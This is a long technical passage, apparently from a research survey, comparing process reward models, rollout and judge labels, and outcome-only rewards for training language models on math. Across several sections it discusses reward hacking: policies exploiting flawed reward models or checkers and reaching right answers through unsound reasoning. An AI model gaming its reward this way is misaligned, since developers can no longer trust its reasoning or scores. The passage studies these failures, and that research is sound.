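Excluding the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, the PRMs' ranking on best-of-8 is the reverse of their ranking on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that best-of-N checks only the final answer, and policies often reach right answers through wrong steps. They hand-checked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that had right answers and found a flawed step in 5.1% of them on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

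Best-of-N can reward a PRM for missing errors. Suppose a policy generates two solutions, one that reaches the right answer despite a false step and one that reaches a wrong answer through an error too subtle for the PRM to detect. A PRM that penalizes the false step will select the wrong answer, while one that misses it may select the right answer. The last column of the table is consistent with this explanation. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels found fewer of the hidden errors than those trained on judge or human labels, but it selected more right answers.

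But the evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks. The best-of-8 gap between rollout and human labels is only one point, and more than two-thirds of it comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data also counts against the explanation, since it was by far the most tolerant of the four but had the lowest best-of-8 accuracy. The detection rates are imprecise too, because they weight four subsets equally and the GSM8K subset has only seven such solutions.

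The general warning about best-of-N still holds, because it follows from what the test measures. It also applies to Math-Shepherd's better result than PRM800K, which Wang and colleagues measured by the accuracy of the selected answers.

### PRMs that score the answer instead of the steps

Under the product and minimum rules, the lowest step score has the most influence on a solution's rank. Zhang and colleagues checked where that score falls in eleven PRMs. In four of them, more than 40% of solutions had their lowest score on the last step, which usually states the answer. The shares were 42.2% for Skywork-PRM-7B, 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM, and 52.9% and 54.6% for two versions of EurusPRM. Zhang and colleagues infer that developers had tuned their PRMs for best-of-N and ended up with models closer to ORMs.

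The figures are better evidence that the shift toward the answer occurs than that rollout labels cause it. EurusPRM derives its step scores from an ORM, so its focus on the answer is expected. Rollout labels don't always produce the shift, since the two PRMs with the lowest shares, 9.1% and 9.8%, were also trained on such labels. One of those two was trained on the same Math-Shepherd data as the PRM with 44.5%. Some low scores on the last step are also legitimate, because a PRM that misses an error in the middle of a solution can still detect that the answer is wrong.

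If rollout labels do teach a forecast, the usual ways of combining step scores are wrong for them. Multiplying makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are:

$$\Pr(\text{all steps right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ right})$$

Step values have no such interpretation, because the value after step 1 already includes the risk of later mistakes. Multiplying it by the value after step 2 counts the same risks twice. For example, a correct solution might have values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and a shorter wrong one values of 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.125 and 0.15, so the wrong solution scores higher. The value at the last step is based on the whole solution, and by that measure the correct one scores higher, 1.0 to 0.3.

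Zhang and colleagues tested this on the best-of-8 task, where majority voting scores 66.2:

| Source of labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard labels, 860,000 | 64.1 | 65.9 | **66.7** |
| Rollouts, hard labels, 3 million | 64.0 | 65.5 | **66.9** |
| Rollouts, soft labels, 3 million | 63.7 | 64.4 | **65.5** |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 64.9 | 64.3 | **65.4** |
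| Judge model | **65.6** | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | **65.6** | 64.9 | 64.7 |

Scoring by the last step works best for all four PRMs trained on rollouts and for neither of the other two. This is good evidence that PRMs trained on rollout labels learn something different. The team's disappointing first result also came partly from the scoring rule, since two of the PRMs trained on rollouts beat majority voting with the last-step score.

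The rule does not hold for every PRM of this kind. In the team's wider tests, the last step's score did slightly worse than the minimum step score for the original Math-Shepherd PRM (64.1 against 64.5), and clearly worse than the product of the step scores for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which follows the Math-Shepherd recipe (63.1 against 64.9). Using only the last score also in effect turns a PRM into an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues concede is not what a PRM is for.

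### Consensus filtering

The team's remedy, consensus filtering, combines rollouts with the judge. It keeps a solution only if the judge and the hard rollout labels agree on where the first error is. In the previous section's pencil solution, the bad subtraction was in step 3, but one lucky rollout moved the hard labels' first error to step 4. A judge that caught the bad subtraction would place the first error at step 3, so the filter would discard the solution.

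About 350,000 of the 860,000 solutions remained after filtering. A PRM trained on them had a ProcessBench F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for unfiltered rollout labels and 46.5 for the judge's labels alone. At this scale, adding rollouts to the judge made the training set smaller without making the PRM more accurate. It also took more compute, because every solution needed both a judge and rollouts.

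A larger experiment gave a more impressive result. Filtering 3 million solutions left 1.5 million, and the effect depended on the type of label:

| ProcessBench F1 | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Hard labels | 40.2 | 66.5 |

With hard labels, best-of-8 accuracy also rose from 65.4 to 67.2. The filtered PRM found errors better than the one trained on human labels, which had an F1 of 56.5. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a PRM trained only on the judge's labels at this size, so it is unclear how much the rollouts contributed.

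Hard labels probably gained so much more because of how the two kinds of label score correct steps. When both methods agree that the first error is in step 5, steps 1 to 4 are very probably right, and hard labels mark them all as 1. Soft labels still record how often the completer succeeded, so on a difficult problem a correct step might get 0.125, the same label the bad subtraction got in the pencil solution. A PRM trained on both examples has trouble telling right steps from wrong ones. The team also trained the two kinds of PRM with different losses (cross-entropy for hard labels, squared error for soft ones), which may explain some of the gap.

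A related experiment varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. The most lenient rule, which required only one success, worked best. Under the strictest rule, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5 and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.5 to 64.4. A stricter rule catches more of the false steps that a completer can repair, but it also marks more correct steps as wrong when the problem is hard. In this dataset the second effect evidently outweighed the first.

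Other researchers have kept soft labels on purpose. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on them to preserve uncertainty, arguing that estimates near 0.5 affect the PRM less than estimates near 0 or 1. However, a step from which the completer truly succeeds half the time also gets 0.5, no matter how many rollouts one runs. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* keeps the chance of success as the target but proposes training on the count of successes, rather than treating a share such as 3 out of 8 as exact. Both approaches make sense if the PRM is meant to forecast success, but neither addresses the objection that it should judge the step itself.

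The filter can also work without a judge. *Athena-PRM* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which deals with problems that include images, keeps the labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This should remove many labels that reflect one completer's ability, but not those where both completers recover from the same false step. Consensus filtering similarly keeps a wrong label whenever the judge overlooks an error that the completer repairs. In the Qwen experiments, the judge and the completer were both Qwen models, which may make shared mistakes more likely.

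### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

The team used this recipe to train two PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, starting from its Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. It generated hard labels from eight rollouts per step, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and discarded solutions where the labels and the judge disagreed. It trained the PRMs to classify each step as correct or incorrect at the step's end. According to Qwen's release notes, users score a step by placing a marker after it and reading the probability the PRM assigns to "correct" there.

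On ProcessBench, the smaller PRM had an F1 of 73.5 and the larger one 78.3. They found 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors in solutions with correct final answers, while none of the other open PRMs in the comparison reached 40%. The smaller PRM also outscored its own judge, which had an F1 of 61.2 when prompted to find the errors directly, presumably because filtering had removed many of the judge's mistakes before training. The test somewhat favoured these models, because the same team built ProcessBench and some of its solutions come from the Qwen2.5-Math models that also supplied training data.

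The gains were smaller when only the answer counted. On best-of-8, the 7B and 72B PRMs scored 67.6 and 69.3, against 66.2 for majority voting and 68.9 for Qwen's 72B ORM. When the policy was the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the 7B PRM scored slightly below majority voting (69.9 against 70.2), and the 72B PRM and the ORM were practically tied. With 64 samples per problem from the smaller policy, on a different mix of six benchmarks, the ORM scored 60.5 and the 72B PRM 59.2. The 72B PRM was much better at finding wrong steps, but it had little or no advantage over an ORM of the same size in choosing right answers.

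### When a forecast is the better target

A correct step can still be useless. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) made this point before the Qwen paper, in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, and used it to argue for value models in search. They tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can start with 10 − 4 = 6, then take 13 − 9 = 4 and finish with 6 × 4 = 24. The opening 13 + 10 = 23 is also correct, but it leaves 4, 9 and 23, which cannot make 24. A PRM that checks correctness would approve both openings. Distinguishing them requires a forecast of whether each can still lead to 24.

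Their value model needs neither step labels nor rollouts from each step. Like the ORM of Cobbe and colleagues, it learns to predict the final outcome after every token, and the loss is the squared error. If a prefix $x$ occurs in $n_x$ solutions with outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_{n_x}$, each either 0 or 1, the score that minimises the loss is their average:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} y_i$$

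This average estimates the step value, which is the chance of success from $x$. But most long prefixes occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones.

When this value model guided a beam search, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B solved 78.7% of the Game of 24 problems from 20 samples, while majority voting over 100 samples solved 11.7%. A PRM trained on logical correctness failed to guide the search. On GSM8K, 65.8% of the final candidates were correct under the value model and 65.9% under the PRM. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to how often a correct step is also helpful. The correctness and helpfulness labels agreed in 98.6% of cases in GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

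The Game of 24 is an extreme case, since any correct arithmetic counts as a correct step. Ordinary math problems lie between it and GSM8K, and harder ones allow more true statements that don't help solve them. Zhang and colleagues tested a search in which the policy proposed eight candidates for each step and the PRM picked one. The search scored 66.6 with their 72B PRM, compared with 66.5 for using the ORM to choose among eight finished solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and they call value models "particularly well-suited" to search.

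Accurate forecasts of success can also help with credit assignment in training, even when steps can't be correct or incorrect. Setlur and colleagues, whose progress rewards measure the change in a prover's chance of success, tested them on a toy task in which the policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. The task involves no reasoning to check, so a step can only be more or less useful. The policy learned about ten times as efficiently with exact progress rewards as with the outcome reward alone, provided the prover was neither too weak nor too strong. The experiment did not test noisy labels.

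AI agents often work towards a goal through a series of actions, each of which can be a good or bad choice without being true or false. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore trains its reward model to predict expected future success after an action, and adds a term for progress between successive steps.

### The judge's own errors

Judges that replace rollouts also make labeling errors. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ProcessBench, taking a majority vote over eight attempts. The model accepted more than 90% of the error-free solutions in every subset, but it located only 62.8% of the errors on GSM8K and 36.6% on Omni-MATH. A PRM trained on its labels will learn to accept many false steps on hard problems, just as one trained on lenient rollout labels does.

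This objection weakens as judges improve. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, already scored an F1 of 87.9 on the same test, and far stronger models now exist. A better completer does not improve rollout labels in the same way, because it also reaches the right answer after more false steps. A judge may still miss the same kinds of errors as the policy it checks, especially if both come from the same model family.

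Correctness is also harder to establish than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they call it "deterministic". ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error, and experts can reasonably disagree about how much justification a step needs. The first three annotators all agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that made it into the benchmark, even though they had reference solutions. Correctness labels are therefore noisy too, although what they measure does not depend on the completer.

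### Which label suits which use

A PRM should score steps for correctness when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof or a worked solution for students, or when the goal is to find the first error so that a person or a model can fix it. A forecast of whether the completer will reach the right answer would give a false step a high score whenever the completer could easily recover from it.

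The best score for choosing among finished solutions by their answers is an accurate estimate of whether each answer is right. An ORM or the last-step score of a value model can provide this. Search over unfinished solutions needs a value, which estimates the chance of reaching a right answer from the current step. Ideally, it reflects the policy doing the search, because a stronger model used to complete the solutions may succeed from a step where that policy would get stuck.

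It may also be possible to combine the two targets. Yu and colleagues trained another PRM on labels that required a step to be correct and to contribute to the right answer. On GSM8K, 67.4% of its final candidates were correct, only about 1.5 points more than with either target alone. On the Game of 24, it learned faster than the value model. These labels take more work to produce.

Whether to train a policy on forecasts of success or on step correctness depends on what the developer wants from it. Rewarding the forecast, or preferably the change in it, directly encourages right answers. But it gives the policy no reason to avoid a false step that usually still leads to a right answer, and such steps are common on hard problems. A correctness reward penalises false steps, but it also rewards true statements that don't help solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy with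 their PRMs, and they list how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as an open question.

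## The case for rewarding only the final answer

A third position is that policies should train on only a rule-based check of the final answer, without step scores. Advocates argue that a policy can't exploit the mistakes of a learned reward model if the reward contains no learned model. They also argue that a policy can learn which steps matter through reinforcement learning, without step labels.

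A PRM is a neural network, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. A policy trained against a PRM for thousands of updates will write more of whatever scores well, including text that the PRM overrates. A program that compares the final answer with a reference answer makes far fewer mistakes that a policy can exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, adds that such a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute. Developers also know exactly what it rewards, which makes failures easier to diagnose. In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues rate rewards that rely on ground-truth checks as the most resistant to hacking.

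One argument for rewarding only the final answer is that errors in crediting individual steps average out over many samples. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this argument for models that judge solutions. Such a model reads a solution, reasons in writing and gives a verdict on the whole solution, and training rewards only the verdict. The paper proves a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning must contain about which steps are correct. The bound is useful only if the verdict is hard to guess in advance, the trained model is usually right, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. The last condition holds less well on hard problems, where ProcessBench's annotators found wrong steps in up to half of the solutions with right answers.

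### Errors in the answer check

Answer checkers also make mistakes. A typical checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy checkers, notes that researchers often treat the result as exact. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is then

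$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 8% of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.90. Training still favours right answers, only a little less strongly. This holds if the errors are random, but if the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, a policy can learn to produce it.

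Code is a harder case, because a test suite rarely covers everything a program should do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a policy against an incomplete suite and found that 8.82% of the rewarded programs failed a stricter one. An audit confirmed that nearly half of these, or about 4% of all rewarded programs, were wrong. The others included adequate programs that the stricter suite had rejected because of its own defects. The policy was rewarded for some wrong programs but did not learn to produce more of them. This one experiment supports the view that even a flawed rule may be hard for a policy to exploit.

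### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence for outcome rewards comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, with a revised version later published in Nature). It describes R1-Zero, a policy that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the final answer, or ran test cases for coding tasks, and the other checked that the policy had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek used no neural reward model, outcome-based or process-based, for reasoning tasks.

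At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, and DeepSeek updated it with GRPO. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 that was not trained for long reasoning, scored 9.3%. R1-Zero's solutions became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward did not depend on either.

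*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the training process.

The original version gave the same reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes. DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but judged their benefits in large-scale training small for the compute they required.

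DeepSeek is a capable team, but it is reporting its experience with PRMs rather than a controlled comparison. Its discussion gives no figures for the PRM experiments and does not describe how the policy hacked the reward. DeepSeek also cautions that its failed attempts don't rule out using PRMs to produce good reasoning models. R1-Zero's results show that a policy can learn to reason well without step rewards, but not whether good step rewards would have made training faster or better.

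The success of outcome training also depended on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers got longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after outcome training, while the standard instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. For smaller models, copying a stronger model's reasoning was more effective than discovering it through outcome rewards. At 32 billion parameters, outcome training reached 47.0%, while fine-tuning a model of the same size on solutions from R1 reached 72.6%.

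R1-Zero's reward constrained only the format of its reasoning, so its text was often hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance.

Some developers still give similar reasons in 2026. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that every training prompt for the Mellum 2 models has an unambiguous programmatic check. The developers therefore avoided training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal", but they do not report testing this choice against step rewards. Researchers who want to add step scores often agree that outcome rewards can be dependable. *VeriGate* (2026) calls them reliable and hard to hack when the checker is trustworthy, and objects only that they are sparse.

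### When outcomes carry too little information

Sparse rewards can stop learning altogether. Under GRPO, when every solution in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives a severe example from a task in which a program can score the reasoning exactly. With outcome rewards alone, 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal, and the policy's true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Training on the exact process score raised it to 0.871. That result shows what a perfect step reward could add, but a learned PRM would be less accurate.

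Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, whose theorem on progress rewards appeared earlier, also examined whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of $n$ solutions and sees only the total reward of each. Jia and colleagues estimate the missing step rewards by choosing the reward function whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^{(i)}, a_h^{(i)}) - R^{(i)}\right)^2$$

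Here $H$ is the number of steps, $s_h$ is the state before step $h$, $a_h$ is the step taken, $R^{(i)}$ is the total for solution $i$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use $\hat r$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in a policy's estimated performance is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

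Because the error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, the paper concludes that outcome supervision is not fundamentally harder than process supervision and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

The conclusion depends on the coverage term $C_{\text{sa}}$, which is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often the data contains it. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each. The data was generated by choosing at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the state records only the step number, the largest ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The same ratio for whole solutions is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues prove a bound that depends on $C_{\text{sa}}$ rather than on the much larger ratio for whole solutions, which a simpler analysis would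 use.

The main obstacle in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted rewards might overrate step 1 by 0.3 and underrate step 2 by 0.3, so the total is right. These errors would mislead a policy that follows the same step 1 with a different step 2. But if many openings lead to the same state, and the data continues from there in the same way whichever opening came first, then each ending follows each opening at some point. If the openings had different errors, no ending could cancel all of them, and some totals would be visibly wrong. The accumulated error must therefore be nearly the same for every route to a frequently visited state. The coverage condition ensures that the new policy mostly stays in such states, so its total error is small too.

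This argument fits language models poorly. When a model writes a solution, its state is the problem plus all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. In the 20-step example, the state before the last step would include all 19 earlier choices, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ would be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in a discussion of preference training that, when the steps are tokens, their measure essentially reduces to the one for whole solutions. They also assume that the data is fixed, and leave to future work the case where the policy keeps generating new solutions, as DeepSeek's did.

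Another assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) compare cases with and without this assumption. When it holds, the required number of solutions grows with $H^4$ under outcome supervision, compared with a lower bound of $H^3$ under process supervision. For 20 steps, this could mean about 20 times as much data. When the outcome is instead 1 only if every step succeeds, their bound implies that a learner may need more than $2^{H-2}$ solutions to get within 1/8 of the best policy, even though $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, that is about 262,000 solutions. A math problem in which any mistake makes the answer wrong resembles this case more than the additive one.

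*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) finds a similar barrier for a simplified policy that generates its own solutions and learns only from the successful ones. The policy starts out getting each step right half the time, so a 20-step solution succeeds about once in a million attempts, and the expected number of attempts needed for a success grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rewarding correct prefixes removes this exponential growth.

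Pretrained models usually start from a much better position. A policy that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time solves the problem in 12% of attempts, so a group of 16 attempts contains about two correct solutions. This would help explain why outcome training worked for DeepSeek's large models and failed for some small ones. A strong base model can avoid the worst of the reward sparsity, but the theory does not show that step labels are unnecessary for language models in general.

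### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Outcome rewards also reinforce bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. Reviewers call such solutions false positives, and the Qwen team's hand checks had already found many of them on hard problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, looked for them in solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. They collected 204 competition problems, 146 asking for an answer and 58 for a proof. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience compared the solutions with official ones, and three different experts reviewed each annotation in turn. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

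| Source of problems | Problems with an answer | Right answers | Sound reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (preliminary round) | 59 | 88.1% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 49.6% |

Over all 146 problems, 39.7% of the solutions were sound. The most common faults in the flawed solutions were logical fallacies (59.8%) and guessing (34.1%), such as trying a few cases and assuming that the pattern continues. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in its results table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which would put the share with flawed reasoning at 42.3%.

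Guo and colleagues treat these flaws as reward hacking. But they examined only models trained with outcome rewards, so they can't show that the reward caused the flaws. Their standard is also strict for problems that ask only for an answer, since a contestant may reasonably find the answer from a pattern without proving it. The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is based on only 13 right answers. Even so, the results show that answer accuracy was a poor guide to whether these models could justify their answers.

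Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the errors in more detail. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined its solutions to problems from four benchmarks, with help from an automated search for recurring faults. They identified six types of false positive:

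| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected conditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing three values and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct value after a confused derivation that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case needed | 18 |
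| Irrelevant errors | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

A miracle step is more serious than a forgotten check on $x$ because it suggests that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. The forgotten check is a gap in an otherwise useful argument.

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The right answer was included for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other false positives. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorised some answers during pretraining, but they describe the link as a correlation. The model may also have used shortcuts to narrow down the answer.

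Developers can reduce lucky guesses by choosing suitable problems. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) shows that flawed reasoning earns rewards more easily when there are few options or the wrong ones are easy to rule out. But a large range of possible answers doesn't stop a model from recalling answers. AIME answers can be any integer from 0 to 999, and Mang and colleagues still found correct answers among the model's immediate guesses. Problems that were not in the pretraining data would be a better safeguard.

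For a rough test of stronger models, they selected 32 questions on which all of their own model's right answers had been false positives. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because they chose the questions to provoke false positives, these shares are a poor guide to the rates in ordinary use.

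### Rubric rewards

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as checking the conditions of a theorem or showing how one step leads to the next, and used the rubrics to score example solutions from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict these scores from the problem, rubric and solution. It detected false positives with an F1 of 0.69, versus 0.38 for an existing PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, and 0.55 for a small model that was simply given the list of error types.

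Two policies were trained for 200 steps with the same settings, one on the rubric reward and one on the outcome reward. On 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems, at least one of the outcome-trained policy's 1,024 attempts had a right answer and reasoning that Gemini judged sound. The share was 62.6% for the rubric-trained policy, or roughly 19 of the 30 problems compared with 8. Counting right answers regardless of the reasoning, the shares were about 58% for the outcome-trained policy and 84% for the rubric-trained one, so the rubric reward improved answers as well as reasoning more than the outcome reward did.

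Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected conditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more room for small slips. They argue that the extra length was not reward hacking because longer solutions were less likely to be sound (a correlation of −0.24). But a policy exploiting the reward model might also produce long, unsound solutions. A better test would be whether longer solutions scored higher on the rubric than they deserved.

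The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how a policy reasons, since nothing else changed between the two runs. It is weaker evidence that a learned reward is safe, because training lasted 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and 17.6% of the solutions with the highest rubric score were still false positives, which a policy could exploit. Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the final solutions. Human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained policy in its judgements, but the benefit of rubrics remains hard to separate from the benefit of a strong teacher.

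### Rollout labels use the same answer check

False positives are a problem for outcome rewards, but they don't favour PRMs trained on rollouts. A Monte Carlo label also counts right final answers, so it accepts the same flawed reasoning in every rollout. The step value that it estimates has two parts:

$$V_c(t) = \Pr(\text{right answer, sound rollout}) + \Pr(\text{right answer, flawed rollout})$$

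Suppose a step is false, but the completer ignores the derivation and recalls the correct answer in 20% of rollouts. The soft label will average 0.2, and with eight rollouts the hard label will be 1 with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. The answer check does not distinguish these successes from rollouts in which the completer corrects the mistake.

An outcome reward applies the final-answer check once per solution. Labelling ten steps with eight rollouts each applies it 80 times, and the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a completer that has memorized an answer can produce it from any step. More rollouts would not fix this. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues would remove some of the error, since they subtract the value before a step from the value after it, which cancels any boost common to both. Human annotators and judge models avoid the problem more directly by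 examining the step itself, though they also make mistakes.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

The case for outcome rewards is weakest where no program can check the outcome. DeepSeek used learned reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless in general conversation. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training led to reward hacking. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It calls scaling up training on such tasks an open challenge.

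Advocates usually advise turning the task into one that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* recommends this wherever possible, but says that learned rewards are needed for open-ended helpfulness. For short answers that vary in wording, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a language model can compare the response with a reference answer without much reward hacking. This comparison works less well for long texts, where there may be many good answers.

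Some proofs can be written in a formal language that a program can check. The outcome is then whether the program accepts the whole proof, which leaves much less room for wrong reasoning to earn a reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy against the verifier for Dafny, a programming language in which developers can prove that code meets its specification. The policy overfit to its training problems even with an exact checker: the average training reward reached 0.752, but the reward on held-out problems fell to 0.539 by the end.

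Proofs in ordinary language still have to be read to be graded. Guo and colleagues built a judge that uses a language model to check each step separately against a list of common errors. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge's F1 for detecting flawed solutions was 83.4, compared with 75.9 when the same model judged each solution as a whole. Adding the list to the whole-solution judge raised its F1 to 82.8, so most of the gain came from the list. Such a judge could supply a reward for proofs, but it is a learned model, so a policy trained against it might exploit its mistakes.

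## Where label errors come from: few rollouts or an imperfect completer

A Monte Carlo label can be wrong because a handful of rollouts gives a noisy estimate of the completer's success rate, or because even the true success rate is a poor guide to whether the step is correct. More rollouts reduce the noise but don't change the true success rate. Researchers disagree about which problem does more damage. If noise is the main problem, developers can fix the labels with more compute or by making better use of the rollouts they have. Otherwise, they need information that the rollouts' final answers don't contain.

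### What eight rollouts can measure

Let $p$ be the step value. The rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, so the number of successes $K$ in $N$ rollouts follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

The soft label is $K/N$, with mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{N}\right] = p \qquad\qquad \text{Var}\left[\frac{K}{N}\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

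The soft label is therefore an unbiased estimate of the step value, so it is right on average, but a single label can be far off. The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, where eight rollouts give a standard deviation of 0.18. In that case, the completer gets exactly four successes only 27% of the time, and it gets two or fewer, or six or more, 29% of the time. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts.

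The hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The table shows how both labels change with more rollouts:

| Rollouts | Standard deviation of soft label, p = 0.5 | Chance of hard label 1, p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 8% | 57% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 15% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 47% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 0.03 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As rollouts increase, the soft label converges to $p$, while the hard label converges to 1 for every step with $p$ above zero. A language model gives most continuations some small probability, so $p$ is rarely zero, and with enough rollouts the hard rule would label almost every step correct. This explains why extra rollouts made the hard labels less accurate in Math-Shepherd's audit.

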